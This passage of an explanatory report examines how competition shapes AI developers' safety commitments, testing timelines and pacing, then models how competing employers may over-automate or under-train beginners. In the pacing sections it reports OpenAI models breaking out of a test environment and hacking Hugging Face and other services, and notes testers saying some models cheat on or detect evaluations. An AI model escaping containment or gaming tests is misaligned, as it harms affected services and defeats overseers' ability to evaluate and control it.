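The race models describe the remaining case, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless, or nobody can tell whether any is. In this case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing".

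Its second promise resembles the strategy of a Stag Hunt player who is careful if the others are. But the condition is hard to meet. Suppose Anthropic had four such competitors and thought each was 80 percent likely to be careful, independently of the others. The chance that all four were careful would be only 41 percent, which is not strong evidence that they were.

Competition was one of several reasons for the rewrite. In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) also said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had moved slowly. It added that some of the safeguards it had foreseen for later models might be impossible for any company to achieve alone, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that called the highest of RAND's security standards for AI models "currently not possible". A developer with no rivals would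 also have faced these testing and security problems. Still, one executive told TIME, as Semafor reports, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

In October 2025, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks considered how much risk their models added compared with competitors' models. The first frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not. The current wording on competitors is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

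| Developer and date | Operative words | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024, replaced February 2026 | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | Anthropic must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025, removed September 2025 | Adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" | None in the quoted line |
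| OpenAI, 15 April 2025 | "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" | OpenAI must confirm the rival's release, find no meaningful rise in overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google, 17 April 2026 | "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low" | Applies to misuse, if similarly capable public models have few safeguards; one consideration among several |

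OpenAI's clause is the most restrictive of these. It requires the company to keep stronger safeguards than the rival it is responding to, whereas Google can consider a model adequately protected against theft if its protection matches that of similar models. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected when OpenAI announced its clause in the shorter form "we may adjust our requirements".

The argument for such clauses is that protecting one model may achieve little if a terrorist can already get help from another, unprotected one. But Williams and colleagues point out that the terrorist may not know about the unprotected model, or may get more help from using both. The argument is weaker still for accidents, because a chatbot that gives dangerous health advice does more damage when more people use it, even if a competitor's is equally bad. Developers also often do not know what safeguards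 their rivals have, since some are secret.

Small concessions can also add up. In a hypothetical case where six developers in turn each accept a 5 percent increase in the total risk because a rival has relaxed, the total ends up 34 percent higher, although no single decision looked reckless. Williams and colleagues also worry about a faster version, in which one developer's defection leads the others to lower their safeguards immediately, so that the least responsible company sets the standard for everyone.

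In theory, a competitor clause could instead discourage developers from dropping safeguards. A developer that hopes to gain customers by dropping a costly safeguard has less reason to do so if it expects its competitors to follow. Similarly, the threat of racing can sustain pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The clause can work this way only if that developer notices the threat, believes it and has something to lose. None of the companies presents its clause as a deterrent, and OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival would weaken any deterrent effect.

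The clauses are better evidence of what developers fear than of what they have done. Anthropic's rewrite removed a constraint on future decisions, but the company says it will maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. OpenAI would have to announce any use of its clause, which gives outsiders something to look for. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that company frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to decide.

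### How long testers get

Testing takes time, so developers who are racing are likely to cut it short. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. According to TechBriefly (2025), the story relied on eight OpenAI staff or outside testers. They said they had been given six months to test GPT-4, and that some worrying capabilities emerged only after two months. One tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

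Published figures show a less regular decline. The longest runs of comparable figures in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* come from METR, a nonprofit that tests what models can do on their own, and the UK's AI Security Institute.

| Model | Launch | Evaluator | Time before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
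| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks, depending on the source |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK institute | 7 days or less |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days |

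OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it launched GPT-4, while testers of GPT-4o started about two and a half months before launch. The big drop in testing time therefore came before the Financial Times report, and METR's testing time then rose before falling again. At Anthropic, the UK institute's testing time fell sharply for Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, another evaluator, gave no formal assessment of that model because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long.

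Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations. Of the models on miclchen's list, only GPT-5 comes close, since METR first received a version of it four weeks before release. But the list covers only models with a disclosed testing time, and it leaves out most of the testing that developers do themselves. Miclchen compiled it with Claude's help and spot-checked the results.

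More recent testimony points the same way as the Financial Times report. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), published in July, some testers say they now get days where they used to get weeks. They also have problems that a longer schedule would not solve:

- Models score so highly on existing tests that the results reveal little, and some models cheat or recognise that someone is testing them.
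- Larger tests use more computing power. For one harder test of hacking ability, an evaluator would have had to buy information about secret software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.
- Several testers often share one connection to a model and soon reach its usage limit.

Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, says testers get short schedules and limited access because developers let them in voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with the developers. A developer with no competitors could treat its testers the same way.

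In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI attributes its faster releases to advances in reasoning, which can produce new capabilities with less training than before. It concludes that it needs automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases, plus occasional deeper investigations. Automation can shorten a test without making it worse, and a small update to a familiar model may need less scrutiny than a new one. But an automated test is less likely to find a danger that nobody thought to look for, and GPT-4's testers apparently needed two months to find some of that model's dangers.

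As AI companies release models more often, long tests use up more of the time in which a model would be its developer's newest. Fourteen months passed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but miclchen's list alone has four OpenAI launches between February and November 2025. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 only 73 days after Opus 4.5. Four weeks of outside testing would take up more than a third of that gap.

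New methods let developers release models more often, but they do not explain why developers use the time saved to release another model instead of testing the last one for longer. Competition is a plausible reason, and City AM describes the shorter tests as part of OpenAI's effort to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI. But a company without rivals might also want to earn money from a finished model as soon as possible. There is no comparable developer without competitors against which to measure the effect of competition.

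### When developers ask to slow down together

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, along with four other services. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies (later 1,171) signed a statement about the speed of AI development, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. It says every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

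The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stresses that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He also wanted companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

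Over the weekend of 12 and 13 September, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slowdown in the improvement of the best models. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within 24 hours. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin thinks the companies see themselves in "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage.

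If AI companies would be more cautious once assured that their rivals would be too, their problem is closer to a coordination failure, and a reliable way to check on one another might solve it. In a true prisoner's dilemma, they would also need penalties or the prospect of retaliation.

It is hard to tell from public statements which of these problems the companies have. A developer that intends to race would still like its rivals to slow down, so it also has reason to sign statements calling for a slowdown. Blaming competitors lets a company present its own speed as forced on it, and warnings about the enormous power of AI also serve as advertising. Quartz described an earlier essay by Amodei, from January 2026, as partly a "positioning statement".

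But the calls carried some financial risk. Martin notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell after the September appeals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety concerns would delay the company's share sale. A company that only wanted to impress investors would probably have chosen another message. The same facts show how strong the pressure against slowing down is, since investors can punish a company for slowing down even if its rivals do too.

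The statements show that many people inside the companies, including some who help set the pace of development, say publicly that they would want a slower pace under some conditions, but not that competition is the only thing preventing a slowdown. Better evidence would be a developer that slowed down to its own disadvantage, or one that kept up its pace after its rivals had verifiably slowed.

### Holding back without an agreement

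In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The reasons were the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework. At that level, the framework calls for halting further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Some training and testing of Astra continued under the strictest controls, while a significant number of other tasks stayed on hold.

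*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the pause was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns. Experts put the computing cost of investigating the attack at $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it monitors, and says the tighter security delayed its research.

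The pause contradicts the simple claim that no developer can slow down alone. It fits Fudenberg and Koh's model better. In that model, a developer holds back even when a rival is racing ahead, if it thinks the danger is high enough. An attack by a company's own models is likely to raise its estimate of the danger. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to act, because another escape could have driven away customers or led to regulation.

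The pause was limited, however. Work on products continued, and eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* notes that the measures did not amount to a development freeze. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, used the announcement to call for tools to coordinate pacing "across labs and across countries", which suggests that the company did not want to keep slowing down alone. The two-week pause also did not test whether rivals would reciprocate, because OpenAI described it as already finished in its August post.

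In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos Preview model from general sale, citing a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. Epoch AI, a research group, later reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws. In June Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The restriction therefore lasted about two months, a noticeable delay when a developer may release its next model in ten weeks.

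Developers have also copied safety measures from one another. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published such policies. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies now use filters like its own to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic had hoped for this "race to the top", in which a company that raises its standards puts pressure on the others to follow. It also says it could introduce its own filters and security measures at reasonable cost. That may explain why these measures spread while the promise to pause, which could put a developer behind its competitors, did not.

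Developers can benefit from safety even without an agreement. Williams and colleagues suggest that a developer with a good record may attract customers, partners and skilled staff, gain influence over future regulation and suffer less damage to its reputation when something goes wrong. These incentives are strongest for faults that buyers notice, such as an assistant leaking a client's files, and weaker for a small chance of a disaster that would mostly hurt people who never bought the product. Williams and colleagues do not estimate the size of any of these benefits.

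The law may give developers another reason for care. A developer that recognises a danger, introduces a safeguard and then weakens it because a rival has none will struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some places would hold all five liable.

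## Why competing employers may automate more than is good for all of them

An employer that replaces staff with AI can harm other employers, because the people it lays off have less money to spend, and most of the lost spending would have gone to other businesses. The employer gets the full saving on wages but bears only a small part of the lost sales.

In 2026 economists published a formal model of automation based on this loss of sales. In the model, employers who fully understand the danger still automate too much, and their profits are lower than if they had all automated less. The mathematics is simple and correct, but it is less certain that real economies work this way, because the result depends on where the money saved on wages goes.

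### What one employer saves and what it loses

Suppose *N* employers make the same product and have the same number of tasks each. A worker costs *w* per task and AI costs *c*, so automating a task saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Integrating AI gets harder as it spreads from routine tasks to awkward ones, so an employer that has already automated a share *a* of its tasks pays an extra *ka* to automate the next one, where *k* measures how quickly this cost rises.

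The worker who did the task loses the wage *w*. New work or transfers make up a share *η* of it, the income replacement rate. Workers spend a share *λ* of their income on this product, so each automated task reduces the employers' combined sales by

*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*.

The employers split total sales equally, so the one that automated the task loses only *ℓ*/*N*. It goes on automating until the saving just covers the integration cost and its own lost sales, at *s* = *ka* + *ℓ*/*N*. This gives

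*a* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*.

If the employers decided together, they would count all the lost sales and choose

*a* = (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

The over-automation is the gap between the two answers, which equals *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k* as long as both lie between 0 and 100 percent.

Take seven employers with *w* = 1, *c* = 0.30, *λ* = 0.5, *η* = 0.30 and *k* = 1. Automating a task saves 0.70 and reduces total sales by 0.35, of which the employer that automates bears 0.05. Each employer automates 65 percent of its tasks, although 35 percent would be best for the seven together. If *w* is one dollar, each employer's results per 1,000 tasks are as follows:

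| Share automated by all seven | Saved by using AI | Integration cost | Lost sales | Change in profit | Income of its workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| 35% | $245 | $61 | $123 | +$61 | $755 |
| 65% | $455 | $211 | $228 | +$16 | $545 |

Going from 35 to 65 percent costs each employer $45 of profit and costs its workers $210 of income, even after counting what they earn or receive elsewhere. Still, no employer can improve its position by stopping at 35 percent, as its change in profit in each case shows:

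| | The other six automate 35% | The other six automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| **This employer automates 35%** | +$61 | −$29 |
| **This employer automates 65%** | +$106 | +$16 |

The employer earns $45 more at the higher rate in either column, and 65 percent is better for it than any other rate, so choosing 65 percent is a dominant strategy. Its extra automation costs each of the other six employers $15, and their extra automation together costs it $90.

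So employers will not solve this problem by talking to each other. They are also in a weaker position than the two developers in Fudenberg and Koh's race model, who could each see when the other sped up and respond to it. There are many employers, they can't easily see how many tasks a rival has automated, and a firm that has paid to install AI has little reason to remove it.

### When the gap grows and when it disappears

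Changing one number at a time in the example shows what the result depends on.

| Change to the example | Employers choose | Best for them together | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| One employer | 35% | 35% | 0 |
| Two employers | 52.5% | 35% | 17.5 |
| 100 employers | 69.7% | 35% | 34.7 |
| Workers recover none of their lost wages | 62.9% | 20% | 42.9 |
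| Workers recover 80% | 68.6% | 60% | 8.6 |
| Workers recover 100% | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Workers recover 120% | 71.4% | 80% | −8.6 |
| The wage falls from 1 to 0.80 | 46% | 22% | 24 |
| Integration gets easier (*k* = 0.35) | 100% | 100% | 0 |

More competition widens the gap because each employer bears a smaller share of the sales lost when it automates. A monopolist bears the whole loss, so it has no gap. The model therefore predicts the most over-automation in industries with many small firms, whereas the usual worry is about large technology companies.

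If displaced workers' income is fully replaced, they go on spending as before, and employers no longer automate more than is good for all of them. If the workers move into better-paid jobs, employers automate too little, because each one captures only part of the extra spending it causes. Research since the 1990s has found that displaced workers suffer large and lasting losses of earnings, which suggests that less than 100 percent of their income is replaced. But total spending also depends on people who didn't lose their jobs. If the money saved on a support worker is used to pay an electrician to wire a data centre, shops near the data centre gain from the electrician's spending, even though the support worker is no better off.

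Even very advanced AI would not necessarily destroy labour income as a whole. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) derives the conditions under which labour income would collapse as the share of automated work approaches 100 percent. Labour income could rise or fall overall, because having fewer tasks for humans lowers it, while AI that makes the remaining workers more productive raises it, as does a growing stock of capital in some cases.

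In the lost-sales model, falling wages reduce excess automation by making it less attractive to firms. But they eliminate the excess only if they fall until workers cost about as much as the AI that would replace them, which would do little to help those workers.

#### The prisoner's dilemma

When AI costs nothing to integrate (*k* = 0), employers automate either everything or nothing. Suppose two employers each pay workers 1 per task, and AI does the same task for 0.60. Workers spend 80 percent of their income on the employers' product and recover 20 percent of any wages they lose. Each automated task then saves the employer 0.40 but reduces total sales by 0.64, and the two employers share that loss equally. The table shows the change in profit per 1,000 tasks, with employer A's figure first.

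| | B keeps its workers | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its workers** | $0, $0 | −$320, +$80 |
| **A automates** | +$80, −$320 | −$240, −$240 |

Both employers automate and both lose $240. This is a true prisoner's dilemma, but it occurs only when AI is moderately cheaper than a worker. The lost sales *ℓ* can never exceed the wage, while the saving *s* approaches the wage as AI gets cheaper. Once *s* exceeds *ℓ*, employers that can integrate AI at no cost would choose full automation even if they decided together. The last row of the larger table shows the same result when integration is cheap but not free. Workers in that row keep only 30 percent of their former income, a severe harm that employers have no shared reason to prevent.

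The model implies that better AI, meaning AI that gets more done per task, makes over-automation worse. An employer with such AI hopes to produce more and take sales from its rivals. When all employers do this, their market shares stay the same and prices fall. They over-automate more, but customers also get more goods for their money. The paper acknowledges that its measure of welfare, which adds up money incomes, understates this gain.

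### Lower prices for the same goods

In the basic version of the model, AI produces the same amount as the workers it replaces, so output does not change however much employers automate. When spending falls, employers sell the same goods at a lower price, and their customers keep every dollar the employers lose in sales.

In the seven-employer example, going from 35 to 65 percent automation reduces each employer's sales by $105 per 1,000 tasks. The employer loses only $45 of profit, because it also cuts its costs. Customers and employers together therefore gain $60. The workers lose $210, which leaves a net loss of $150:

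| Group | Change when automation rises from 35% to 65% |
|---|---|
| Customers, through lower prices | +$105 |
| Employer | −$45 |
| Its workers | −$210 |
| Total | −$150 |

So automation can waste resources, but the fall in sales is a poor measure of the waste. The employers spend $90 on AI and $150 on integrating it, and the workers this frees earn $90 elsewhere, which leaves a loss of $150. This assumes that the price of AI reflects its real cost, that all the replacement income comes from productive new work, and that workers put no value on their free time. If the $90 came from taxpayers instead of new jobs, the loss would be $240. If the freed workers found jobs as productive as their old ones, they would produce $300 elsewhere and the economy would gain $60.

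A joint decision by employers to limit automation would also have losers. Workers would gain much more in income than they lost through higher prices, but customers who work in other industries would only pay more. To them, the agreement would look rather like a cartel.

### Where else the money can go

The example assumes that workers spend half their income on their own industry's product, which is implausible for most industries. Call-centre workers, for instance, spend almost nothing on call-centre services. If the share were 1 percent, seven employers would automate 69.9 percent of their tasks, while as a group they would prefer 69.3 percent.

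The lost spending still hurts someone, usually the shops and landlords in a town like the one at the start of this report. According to the paper that presents the model, looking at one sector therefore understates the problem, because layoffs in each sector reduce spending in all the others. That may be true of the total harm, but the call-centre companies would not gain much by agreeing among themselves to limit automation, since the losses fall on other businesses. Trade can also move the losses abroad. When an American company drops its support contractor in Manila, shops in Manila lose business, and the company's own sales are at even less risk. Each employer loses much from the others' automation only if nearly all of them automate at once.

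In a whole economy, however, the savings from automation are also income for the firms' owners, who may spend them. Suppose the owners of the seven firms spend half their profits on the firms' product. Each firm then behaves as if it had three competitors instead of six, and automates about 61 percent of its tasks instead of 65. The level that is best for the firms jointly stays at 35 percent, so most of the excess automation remains.

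In this version of the model, the firms lose any money the owners do not spend on the product. But an owner may put that money in a bank, which lends it to a company that pays builders to put up a warehouse. Whether saving turns into investment in this way depends largely on interest rates, which the model leaves out.

### A slump or a boom

In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) model automation in a whole economy with a central bank. Workers spend everything they earn. The owners of capital, roughly the richest tenth of households, save more of their income as they get richer, because they value wealth for its own sake. In the numerical example, AI lets firms automate more tasks and raises the owners' share of income from 40 to 43 percent. At full employment, this would eventually raise output by 10 percent.

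If the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged, owners end up spending the same amount on consumption and investment as before. Workers spend exactly what they earn, so the owners' income must equal the owners' own spending, which means it also stays the same. If output starts at 100 and owners receive 40, then when their share rises to 43 percent, output must fall to about 93, because 43 percent of 93 is about 40. Workers' income falls from 60 to 53, and many of them are out of work.

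Firms automated to cut costs and sell more, but many firms now sell less, sometimes including the ones that automated. Fornaro and Wolf call this a "paradox of productivity". As in the lost-sales model, each firm ignores how its automation reduces spending at other firms. But in this example, workers bear the entire loss. Owners as a group have the same income as before, so they would not have gained by holding back together.

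If the central bank sets interest rates so that everyone who wants a job has one, the same technology and the same decisions by firms produce a boom. It begins when firms invest in the equipment they need for automation. Workers' consumption falls at first but later rises above its starting point, since 57 percent of 110 is about 63, compared with 60 before.

So the danger arises when firms automate and nothing replaces the lost spending. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, similarly argues in a review of technology and jobs that growth in other sectors can more than make up for lost jobs "as long as we maintain aggregate demand". The fixed interest rate is a useful benchmark but a poor forecast, because a central bank would normally respond to a slump.

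Fornaro and Wolf see limits on what a central bank can do. In the early years of automation, firms need fewer workers but have not yet built enough equipment to make each one much more productive, so keeping everyone employed requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so real wages have to fall through rising prices. A central bank that refused to allow any extra inflation would cause unemployment.

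The other limit comes later, when the investment boom fades and workers' smaller share of income holds back consumption. Full employment may then require an interest rate below zero, which a central bank can't easily set. In a version of the example where safe bonds start with a real return of about 0.5 percent, the interest rate falls to zero after some years, and output stays below the economy's capacity.

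They stress that they are not predicting a slump, or even calling it the most likely outcome. If people expected AI to bring much faster growth, for instance, they might spend and invest more from the start.

#### When AI reaches only part of the economy

A central bank also has trouble if job losses are concentrated in a few industries, because it can't lower interest rates for those industries alone. Bank of Canada economists Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026) model an economy with two sectors in *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*. AI changes only one of the sectors, which receives 30 percent of spending. In the basic version, workers can't move between sectors and wages can't fall in the short run.

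If AI takes over tasks from workers, the central bank has to cut its interest rate by 3.34 percentage points, from about 4.2 to 0.8 percent, to restore full employment. If AI instead makes workers better at their existing tasks, with the same gain in potential output, a cut of 1.48 points is enough. In both cases the lower rate also increases spending in the other sector, where everyone already has a job, so prices there rise.

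In the model, automation can also raise firms' costs. Each firm replaces workers with equipment to save money, but when all firms in the sector want more equipment and the supply is fixed, its price rises by more than they save. This pecuniary externality, an effect that firms have on each other through prices, does real damage because wages can't adjust. If the supply of equipment could grow quickly, the effect would be weaker and costs might fall.

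If workers can move to the unaffected sector without cost, the interest rate cut needed under automation shrinks from 3.34 to 1.05 points. But Brault and colleagues warn that low interest rates may delay the move by keeping people in jobs that will disappear anyway.

Other models of a whole economy reach different results because they treat saving differently. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), giving a larger share of income to households that spend more reduces output, because the economy saves and invests less. Fornaro and Wolf find that extra spending raises output in a slump, when it puts idle people to work, but that extra consumption by workers crowds out investment at full employment.

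A fall in consumption after a wave of automation would also not prove the lost-sales argument. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models an adverse case in which automation lowers consumption and shrinks the capital stock by about a fifth. The model combines several causes, including faster-wearing equipment and fewer highly skilled workers, and the paper warns against attributing the result to weak demand alone.

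#### What would count as evidence

According to the paper that introduced the lost-sales model, displacement has not reached the scale or speed needed to test it. If workers find new income about as fast as AI displaces them, the effect may stay too small to detect. The paper describes its contribution as finding a weakness in how markets work, and does not claim that a crisis is under way.

The economists would look for falling profits during mass layoffs, because a technology that cuts costs should normally raise profits. But profits can also fall for many other reasons, such as a recession or AI projects that cost more than they save. They suggest starting with customer support, software services and the back offices of banks. These industries are automating early, but their workers buy little of what they produce, so the lost spending would hardly affect the industries' own profits. Shops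 and restaurants in places that depend on such jobs would be a better place to look.

### Paying workers more than their next-best job would

Other theories of excessive automation do not depend on a shortage of spending. One starts from a fact that also causes the waste in the seven-employer example. An employer compares the cost of AI with the wage, but the economy gains only what the freed worker produces next, which may be worth less than the wage.

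Suppose a worker earns $27 an hour and could earn $20 in the next-best job. Economists call the extra $7 a rent. It may exist because a union bargained for it, the law requires a licence for the job, or the employer pays well to keep staff motivated. A machine that does the work for $24 an hour saves the employer $3 an hour, but it leaves the economy $4 an hour worse off, because it uses $24 worth of equipment to free someone who produces $20 worth elsewhere. Any machine that costs between $20 and $27 an hour saves the employer money but makes the economy worse off, while one that costs less than $20 benefits both.

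In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) estimate how much this mattered in the United States between 1980 and 2016. They find that automation pushed people out of jobs that paid them about 35 percent more than their other options. Within the groups most exposed to automation, wage losses were largest between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay, as one would expect if employers automated the best-paid jobs first. They calculate that lower costs from automation raised productivity by 3 percent over the whole period, but that the loss of well-paid jobs cancelled 60 to 90 percent of this gain.

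This evidence comes from actual automation, and the lost-sales model has no such evidence yet. But the evidence covers industrial robots and office software, and may not apply to AI that can write code or answer legal questions. The estimates also depend on distinguishing rents from rewards for skill, which Acemoglu and Restrepo do using several indirect signs, such as how much pay people lose after a layoff and how rarely they quit.

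This theory does not depend on competition between employers. In the example, the employer and the worker could both do better by agreeing on a wage of $23, which is less than the machine costs and more than the worker's next job pays. The problem arises when something prevents that bargain, such as a national pay agreement or an employer's fear that lower pay would lead to worse work. The theory therefore requires that wages do not adjust fully when a machine becomes available.

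### Workers who cannot borrow

A displaced worker's income often falls sharply and then partly recovers. Borrowing against the later income would help in between, but banks rarely lend to people who have just lost their jobs. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) shows that this difficulty in borrowing can lead firms to automate too fast.

Suppose a firm's investment in automation lowers an affected worker's income by $100 this year and raises it by $120 next year. At an interest rate of 5 percent, next year's $120 is worth about $114 today, so the investment looks worthwhile. But a worker who can't pay the rent may value a dollar now as much as $1.50 next year. To that worker, next year's $120 is worth only $80 today. Firms use the market interest rate to decide and ignore this difference. These figures are invented, and in Beraja and Zorzi's model the gains from automation go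 partly to other people, but firms and affected workers still value present and future income differently.

This, too, is a pecuniary externality that causes a net loss. In a version of the model fitted to US data, automation takes 16 years to get halfway to its final level if the government does nothing. At the best pace the government could set, it would take 22 years. Automation ends up at about the same level either way, so the argument is for slowing automation while people change occupations.

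The estimated overall benefit of slower automation is modest, equivalent to a 0.20 percent rise in consumption. Workers in automated occupations gain 0.80 percent, while other current workers lose 0.19 percent and later generations lose 0.08 percent. In a 2022 draft, Beraja and Zorzi had put the overall gain at 4 percent, so its size depends on how one builds the model. They also prove that, in a simpler version of the model, a government with the right additional labour market policies could help displaced workers without hurting anyone else.

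### Taxes and technologies that add little

Taxing labour more heavily than machines can also lead an employer to automate a job when a worker would cost less before tax. Suppose the job costs $100 with a worker and $110 with a machine. If the government adds 25 percent to the cost of labour and 5 percent to the cost of the machine, the employer would pay $125 for the worker or $115.50 for the machine, so it buys the machine.

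Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) argue in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that the US tax system favours automation. A Brookings summary of their paper puts the effective tax rate on labour above 28.5 percent. It singles out bonus depreciation, which lets companies deduct much of the cost of equipment immediately instead of over the equipment's lifetime. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that replacing the US taxes of the 2010s with the best possible taxes on labour and capital would have raised employment by 4.02 percent. In their account, much of the lost employment comes from what economists call "so-so technologies", machines that barely outperform the workers they replace and so add little to productivity.

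The Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favours lower taxes on investment, disputes this. Using the example of self-checkout machines in grocery stores, *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that the argument leaves out the productive things cashiers can do once they no longer work the tills. This objection affects the size of the loss more than whether there is one. In the example above, the tax rules waste $10 if the displaced worker produces $100 worth of something else, and $110 if the worker finds nothing else to do.

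## Entry-level jobs: the incentive to train beginners and the evidence on displacement

Employers can also harm one another by hiring too few beginners. A law firm that gives contract review to an AI system needs fewer first-year lawyers. It will still need experienced lawyers in ten years, but it can hope to hire them from other firms. If every firm plans to do this, there won't be enough experienced lawyers for all of them.

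The worry is that AI will take over the simple work that has long funded beginners' training. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano notes that a law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. This covers the associate's salary and makes training worthwhile for the firm. Garicano also cites a technology executive who told a New York Times columnist that the executive's company had stopped hiring software engineers below a level that usually requires three to seven years of experience, because AI tools could do the simpler work.

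### Who pays for general skills

In the 1960s the economist Gary Becker asked who would pay to teach general skills, which many employers can use. An employer that pays for them may lose the trained worker to a rival with a better offer. In Becker's theory, workers therefore pay for general training themselves by accepting low wages while they learn. Many beginners have no money to live on in the meantime, so they also compensate the employer with extra work. *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* (Fudenberg and Rayo, 2019) models an apprentice who is short of cash and can leave at any time. Under the contract that is best for the employer, the apprentice works harder than is efficient, for low or no wages.

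Becker assumed that competition raises a trained worker's pay until it matches what the worker produces, so a firm gains nothing by hiring away workers that another firm trained. In the late 1990s Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke pointed out that employers often pay trained workers less than they produce, for instance because changing jobs is costly. An employer can then profit from general training and may pay for some of it. But if the worker leaves, the next employer gets the profit without having paid for the training, an effect called the training externality.

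In this example, which uses invented figures, two employers compete for the same staff. Training a beginner costs $90,000 in pay and supervision, and the beginner's work brings in $60,000, so the net cost is $30,000. Once trained, the worker brings in $100,000 more than the employer pays them, but half of trained workers move to the other employer. An employer can therefore expect $50,000 back on its $30,000 net cost, so it trains beginners whether or not the other employer does.

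Now AI takes over most of the simple work, and a beginner brings in only $10,000. The net cost of training rises to $80,000, but the employer that pays it still expects only $50,000 back. In each cell, the first figure is for employer A and the second for employer B:

| | B trains | B does not train |
|---|---|---|
| **A trains** | $20,000, $20,000 | −$30,000, $50,000 |
| **A does not train** | $50,000, −$30,000 | $0, $0 |

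This is a prisoner's dilemma, and neither employer trains beginners. It arises whenever the net cost of training is between $50,000 and $100,000. Below that range, each employer trains for its own benefit. Above it, the employers would lose money even if both trained, though the beginners might still gain.

### How AI changes the bargain between senior and junior

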